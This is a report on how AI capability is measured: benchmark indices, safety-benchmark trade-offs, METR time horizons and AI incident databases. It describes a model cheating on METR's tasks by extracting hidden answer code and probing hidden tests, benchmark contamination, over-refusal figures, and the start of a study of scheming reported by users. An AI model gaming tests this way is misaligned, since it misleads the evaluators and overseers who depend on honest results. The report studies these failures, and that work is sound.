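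Readers often can't tell whether a model's reasoning feature, which lets it work through a problem at length before answering, was on during testing. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed this.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where a free-text answer had to match the expected one exactly. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM gave models worked examples first and the new study did not. The comparison covered only three models, so these correlations are very rough.

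#### Missing scores that don't depend on the result

Testing 179 models on 38 benchmarks would give 6,802 scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324, so about 81% were missing. Many of these gaps do little harm. For example, few people would test a weak old model on research-level mathematics, but the method accounts for such gaps by estimating both the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

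The gaps are more harmful when developers choose which scores to publish after seeing the results. Suppose a model's scores on eight tests vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and its developer publishes only the four that most exceed expectations. On average, the published scores will be about 3.6 points too high. A model can enter the index with only four results if they aren't too close to 0% or 100%.

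Epoch acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they publish. It runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which include results whether or not they are flattering. This reduces the bias, but the score of a new model that outsiders haven't yet tested much will depend more on its developer's figures.

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but give little information about how hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason.

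### Faulty questions and tuning for the test

The logistic curve rises to 100%, but invalid questions, like those Stanford researchers found in widely used benchmarks, can make a perfect score impossible. These questions matter little when models score 30%, but they can hide most of the difference between two very good models.

Suppose that 10% of the questions on a test have wrong answer keys, and that a model gets no marks for answering them correctly. Two models are 3.6 and 6.9 units above the test's difficulty, and the slope is 1. They would score 97.3% and 99.9% if all the answer keys were right, but they score 87.6% and 89.9% on the faulty test. If we put the faulty scores into the formula, the models appear to be only 0.2 units apart, although the true gap is 3.3. Results from harder tests would partly correct this, if any were available.

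Errors of this kind make good models look worse, while contamination usually makes them look better. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so that the model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. Developers can also tune a model for a particular style of test without using its questions.

Using more benchmarks dilutes the effect of tuning a model for only a few of them. Suppose a model would score 50% on each of four equally difficult tests with slopes of 1, but its developer tunes it for one of them and it scores 80% on that test. The average rises to 57.5%, and the estimated capability rises by 0.30 units. With twelve such tests, the same tuning would add only 0.10. But if the developer tunes for all twelve, the extra tests don't help, because they share the same bias.

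Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would understate the gap between open and proprietary models.

Benchmark contamination can distort a trend while barely changing the ranking of models, so checking only the ranking can miss it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites his separate work on an AI price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost the same, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

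### Do different benchmarks measure different things?

An index loses little information if its benchmarks all measure much the same ability, but much more if they measure separate ones. Desai and colleagues tested this with an approach that Campbell and Fiske developed for psychology. It checks for *convergent validity*, which means that tests of the same concept agree with each other, and *discriminant validity*, which means that they agree less with tests of other concepts.

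The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how each one ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks because they barely separated the models or because of the formatting problems described above.

Capability benchmarks agreed well within each group, and often just as well across groups. A model's rank on reasoning tests predicted its rank on knowledge tests about as well as it predicted its rank on other reasoning tests. Summarisation was the exception. When the researchers analysed individual answers, a single underlying ability predicted results on reasoning and knowledge tests nearly as well as two separate abilities did. This supports using one capability score and weakens the case for reporting "reasoning" and "knowledge" as separate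 achievements.

Safety benchmarks often disagreed even within a group. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several behaviours that need not correlate.

They also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect was especially clear for tests in which a language model marks the answers. Campbell and Fiske saw a similar effect in the 1934 data on schoolchildren.

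Some benchmarks may be mislabelled. BBQ is meant to test social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings from reasoning tests than with rankings from other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

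#### Two tests of the same data with different answers

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tasks, measure anything that a general score misses. He took his data from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores.

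The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The benchmarks fitted a single common factor, and the economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. When Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, the largest still accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

For the predictive test, he hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear for the four benchmarks taken together. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

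These answers are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, the structural test can detect a second factor only if it is quite strong, while weaker patterns can still improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the useful information missing from the single score isn't specific to economic work. The other economic benchmarks remained among the predictors, so we can't tell from these results whether economic benchmarks as a group add anything new.

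Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models are better, so this isn't simply an error, but a ranking of models released a year apart will mostly reflect when they came out.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view using more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted hidden answers better than the general factor alone. Many of the models were modified copies of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

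### Safety scores that cancel out

Averaging assumes that a higher score is better on every test and that models that score higher on one test don't tend to score lower on another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that these assumptions can fail badly. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks. They then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark from its individual answers, giving every question its own difficulty and slope. Using the 134 models with complete data, they looked for factors common to the benchmarks.

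One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but caution that these names only summarize the patterns. A single dimension fitted poorly, but they also caution that the data don't clearly settle whether there are two dimensions or three.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both score models higher for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off with different methods, although both studies used a version of OR-Bench.

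Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, and after retraining it refuses 90% and answers 70%. The average is 80% both times, although users would notice the difference. The result also depends on how many tests of each kind there are. The suite includes five benchmarks of harmful requests and one of over-refusal. If the model scored the same on all five, retraining would raise the average of the six from 73% to 87%, and a developer could describe the model as safer when it had mostly become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

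Fitting the logistic model used by the Epoch index wouldn't solve this. Its slopes must be positive, so a more capable AI model can never have a lower expected score on any benchmark. If scores on one test fall as scores on the others rise, the best possible fit for that test is a nearly flat curve, which gives the test little influence on the capability scale.

### When one number is enough

A single index works best for tracking general-purpose models over several years, because few benchmarks stay useful for that long and capability scores correlate enough for one number to capture most of the differences between models. The index should include its margin of error and a list of the benchmarks it combines. Scores much higher or lower than the index predicts are also worth publishing, because they may reflect a model's speciality, unusual test conditions or tuning.

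The index is less reliable for detecting sudden changes. In a summary for general readers, Epoch AI wrote that the method could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months in simulated data. But the paper reports false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, enough to raise a 10% probability that progress had sped up to 23%. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, but not much more. On real data, the method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the researchers' threshold of 2.

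Separate scores are better for choosing between models released around the same time, since the general trend is little help to a buyer comparing them. They are also better when one ability matters more than the overall level. For example, a model built for cyberattacks could be dangerous even with a mediocre general score. When safety tests involve a trade-off, the scores for both sides need to be reported. Anyone who averages them should explain the weights, because choosing the weights means deciding how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer.

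Before adding a new benchmark to an index, the index's developers can run a version of Zhu's predictive test by hiding the new scores, predicting them from existing benchmarks and measuring how much remains unexplained. If the predictions are nearly perfect, the new benchmark adds little for now, although it may become useful once the older ones saturate. If the predictions are poor, the developers should rerun the new benchmark before claiming that it measures a separate ability, since noisy scores are also hard to predict.

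## Why measures of the same models diverge

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports capability as a time horizon, measured in hours of skilled human work. This unit is more familiar to most people than a score on the Epoch index. METR's time horizons have attracted a lot of attention since 2025, but it has published figures for a single model that differ by a factor of more than 20. Such differences often come from choices about testing and scoring.

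### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to make timed attempts at each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks lack usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

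METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve has the same S-shape as in the Epoch index, but the logarithm of task length takes the place of benchmark difficulty. In a research note from March, METR (2026) sets out a formula that simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but with a slope of 0.6 it is only about a tenth.

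Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives each of them less weight. A family of four similar tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The professionals also had no prior knowledge of the projects, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

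A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Half the time or four times in five

METR's March note gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Someone could therefore truthfully say that the model handles a day and a half of work, or that it handles little more than an hour. A programmer who can test the output and throw away the failures may care more about the 50% figure. The 80% figure matters more if mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

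The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, where there are few results to correct it. With the real data, Opus 4.6's curve predicts a success rate of about 37% on 30-hour tasks, although METR has no tasks longer than that. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

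### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
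|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If horizons double every four months, the difference between the first and last rows amounts to about a year and a half of progress.

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it didn't cheat. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes, whether or not it cheats. Leaving the attempts out can also distort the results, because the model cheated on several of the most informative long tasks, and METR then had no results for them.

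METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Using other evidence was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied the scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

### The harness around the model

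ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gave two best scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations instead of cutting them off.

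On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later suggested the same.

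TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a misleading comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol. However, the higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do in OpenAI's products.

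Humans can solve all of the games, but the benchmark also scores how few moves a player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get only 48% on this measure, so a headline comparing a model's 38% with a human 100% would mix two kinds of score.

Harnesses don't always matter this much. When METR (2026) moved its tests to different software in January, it reran five models on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were small compared with the margins of error.

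### Corrected questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, whose hardest part is Tier 4. In an earlier article, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the true figure was at least 42%. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

Scores rose without any change to the models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old version of Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the new one. The corrections alone can't quite account for the increase. Epoch keeps two problems public and normally reports scores on the rest, which leaves 48 problems in the old version and 41 in the new one. A score of 35% on the old version is about 17 correct answers. Even if GPT-5.5 had kept all of those and solved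 all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. Some of the increase may therefore come from luck or different test settings.

The ranking of models hardly changed, so the old set was still useful for comparing models tested on it, but it was much less useful for judging how close they were to the maximum score. A trend line joining old scores to new ones would also be wrong. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later claimed 98% for Astra, but part of that 60-point difference comes from the corrections.

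Smaller changes had already affected the old set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. Epoch reran only some recent, high-performing models, so older scores may still reflect the lower limit.

### Too few long tasks

METR has too few tasks at the top of its scale. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for five of those. The Decoder counts five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warns that measurements above that level are unreliable.

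The suite has so few tasks that a handful can change the result. METR has published about 15% of them. When it left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6 could have trained on the answers to public tasks, but Anthropic denied this, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

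Small gaps in the data can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post from 2025, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimates, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually a little too high. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR stresses that the right adjustment could be much smaller or larger.

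### Do the trends agree?

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's January 2026 update, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, gave several different rates.

| Models released since | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
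| 2019 | Old or new | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 | New | 89 days | 17 times |

Rates of progress measured from different start dates can differ and all be correct. If progress sped up in 2024, a trend line that starts in 2019 averages the slower years with the faster ones. The 196-day figure also relies on old estimates for the earliest models, because METR didn't retest them.

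The real disagreement is between rates that cover the same period but use different tasks. On the new tasks, the estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so strictly speaking the two sets measure different quantities. It considers the new set better overall, but neither set is a random sample of software work.

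Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Anthropic also described a doubling roughly every four months. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth in a year, compared with 17-fold at 89 days. Over two years, growth would be 64-fold, compared with nearly 300-fold.

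In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered its recent 50% horizon estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Spread over two years, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days, so the correction can't explain most of the gap.

The choice of threshold probably explains more of the divergence. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported roughly tenfold growth a year. Commenters on the post observed that 80% horizons had recently grown more slowly than 50% horizons, and some suspected that noise was inflating the latest 50% figures. METR's experiments with different curves support that suspicion. METR describes the two long-term trends as very similar, so the choice of threshold may matter only for the newest models.

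The Epoch index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The index roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so it can rise steadily while the horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially. One doubling corresponds to about five index points if horizons double every four months, and to about 3.5 if they double every 89 days. We can't determine from the index alone which doubling time is right, but the conversion by Ho and colleagues gave four to five months, which supports the slower rate. A steady rise in the index would be harder to reconcile with a doubling time that kept shrinking.

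The index and METR's horizons both show that progress became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Their agreement is useful evidence because they use different units and mostly different tests. But both rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train their models on similar tasks. If that training made models better at tests than at ordinary work, both measures would exaggerate the speed-up.

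Recent models have done better on the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tasks than the earlier trend predicted. This is consistent with the Epoch index, because one field can accelerate without moving a general index much. Growth rates vary across other subjects too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months across science questions, mathematics contests and software, so sources that report different doubling times for different fields may all be correct.

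None of these comparisons establishes what has happened since the spring of 2026. METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May, and the June results for GPT-5.6 Sol are too uncertain to extend it. Any apparent slowdown or acceleration in horizons after that point would reflect the test more than the models.

### What a new analysis of METR's data changes

METR assumes in its formula that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but hardly at all between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so a model that can do a three-minute task needs only a little more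 ability to do a 25-minute one.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart don't always represent equal progress. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

To test their method, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their method beat a version of METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

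The overall growth still appears when each model's ability is estimated directly, without converting it to human time. Nguyen and Fithian also made these direct estimates, which after rescaling were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The speed-up since 2024 would therefore look much the same on a chart of ability. The meaning of the units changes, however, because METR's published figures may track ability better than they track the length of task a model can do.

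Another reason to distrust narrow margins of error is that a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Adding longer tasks would raise METR's ceiling, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than a day. If it levels off again, a jump from a 20-hour horizon to a 200-hour one could also be easy. They recommend publishing a chart of difficulty against human time with every new set of horizons, so that readers can see where difficulty levels off.

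## What incident databases record and miss

Nobody knows how many AI incidents happen, whereas a benchmark tester knows how many questions there were and how many the model got wrong. Each incident database holds only the incidents that its editors or software happened to find, so it is useful to know its *reporting probability*, the chance that an incident ends up in it. For databases built from news, that chance is probably close to 100% for a fatal robotaxi crash and close to zero for a job application that software wrongly rejected.

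### Four collections, three sources

Researchers often use the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository in addition to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD's monitor | MIT's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near-harm that implicates an AI system | Sudden events that become public and bring disruption, loss or crisis; also controversies | Actual harm ("incidents") and plausible future harm ("hazards") | Whatever the AI Incident Database accepts |
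| How entries get in | Anyone can submit; editors search and review | Anyone can submit; staff review | Software takes AI stories from a commercial news feed every day | Copied from the AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies them | People | People | Language models | Language models |
| Size | Entry numbers had reached 1470 by the end of April 2026 | 905 in May 2024 | About 19,500 in December 2026, hazards included | No incidents of its own |

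Databases define incidents differently enough to change what a count means. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and found three that might not qualify as incidents elsewhere. In one, Adobe had trained an image generator on a competitor's pictures, and in another, journals had published papers with AI-written introductions. The AI Incident Database doesn't define harm strictly, and according to Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, it advises contributors to record a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that one occurred.

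The OECD's total is the largest partly because it includes hazards. Six of the 17 entries that the OECD dated 1 December 2026 were hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset values could collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Some of the other 11 are debatable too. One, filed as an incident, combines a real attack on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

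Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three original databases as they stood in September 2026. They discarded OECD entries that involved no actual harm or no real role for AI and grouped records of the same event, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the two databases that people edit, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The other 6,129, about two thirds of the total, were only in the OECD's monitor.

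The two edited databases also differ a lot from each other. If the AI Incident Database kept growing at its spring pace, it had roughly 1,600 entries by September, and well over 1,000 incidents would appear only in AIAAIC. The two aren't fully separate, though, since by May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database.

### Duplicates and labels

News coverage of a single incident can continue for years, from the accident to the investigation to a lawsuit. Editors at the AI Incident Database group all of this coverage under one entry. In March 2025, the database had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

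The OECD's software compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, using a language model to check whether they belong together. It adds further articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that articles published later will probably become a separate event, so a court case over an earlier incident could count as a new one. The attack on Canadian government networks appears twice among those entries for 1 December, once on its own and once with the British test.

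Allmendinger and colleagues counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. They first looked for records that shared an article, then for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other. A language model sorted the second set into groups. It was told to keep records separate when in doubt, because losing an incident to a wrong merger is worse than leaving a duplicate. That is a reasonable choice, but some of the 9,001 incidents are probably duplicates.

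The OECD's monitor also uses language models to select what it counts. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify every article separately, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. Until that is finished, a chart that spans November 2024 partly compares the output of two classifiers. The OECD's description of its method also gives two rates of output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, which amount to about 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

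MIT tested how well language models label incidents by comparing their labels with those of two human experts on ten incidents. The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so a chart of "severe" incidents depends a lot on who rated them. Several models did as well as the experts on severity, but on the risk categories of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' consensus less than would be expected by chance. Better instructions brought one model up to the human standard, but MIT tested those instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

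### What the news leaves out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that news-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or diffuse harms. A deepfake of a film star is newsworthy the day it appears, while a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a few pounds a month may never make the news.

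The recorded incidents are also spread unevenly across countries. In May 2024, 47% of AIAAIC's incidents were in the United States and about 2% in India, according to Agarwal and Nene. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit an incident to that database, but four named people had submitted about half of its incidents.

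With so few contributors, the count depends on where they look. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026, while an editor was searching news sources in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. A chart of new entries by country could wrongly suggest that AI harm had only just reached the Balkans.

Even the results of a perfectly consistent search would depend on what journalists find interesting. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some shrank, and other themes came and went. As with incidents' share of all AI news, a theme's share can fall even when its number of entries rises. If privacy accounts for 20% of 1,000 entries one year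 and 15% of 1,600 the next, privacy entries rise from 200 to 240.

The people who know most about AI failures usually work at the companies, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal liability. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but eight years later they mostly haven't. A company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to hand that document to the person's lawyers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result.

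Companies collect complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". He recommends that their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record.

He advises governments to start by collecting security incidents, since they already have systems for sharing software vulnerabilities and face less political resistance there. If governments did this, security problems would make up a growing share of recorded incidents, even if nothing else changed.

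### Sources that don't start from news

#### Reports required by law

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes how little the current reporting laws will contribute to public counts:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Where the reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents", defined in a way that leaves out many harms | National authorities or the EU's AI Office, with no duty to combine or publish them |
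| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities, with no duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State authorities, with no duty to publish |

The framework identifies no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reports as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts China, where a 2023 regulation requires AI companies to report illegal content to the government. Whether that is incident reporting depends on the definition, and a count of banned chatbot answers would be a poor measure of harm. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define AI incidents much more broadly and could lead to federal reporting.

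A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee complete data. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that one system rarely serves both learning from failures and punishing them, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. They recommend several channels for different groups of people, as in US aviation. One study estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Nobody can estimate what share of any kind of AI incident gets reported.

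#### Company disclosures

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these companies' filings mentioned known AI incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings, the companies reported 33, or less than 2%. For half of the incidents, the company's filings didn't mention that type of risk before or after the event.

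Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies can expect lawsuits if they cause a crash but rarely face consequences for damaging public debate.

Filings are also a poor source on the best-known AI developers. OpenAI is not registered with the SEC, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The researchers began with the databases and then searched the filings, so their figures can't show whether filings contain incidents that the press missed.

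Since 2023, the AI Incident Database has recorded official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents.

#### What users post

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched social media posts by users for evidence of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't want, and of related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. People often post screenshots when a chatbot or coding assistant does something alarming, so the researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026.

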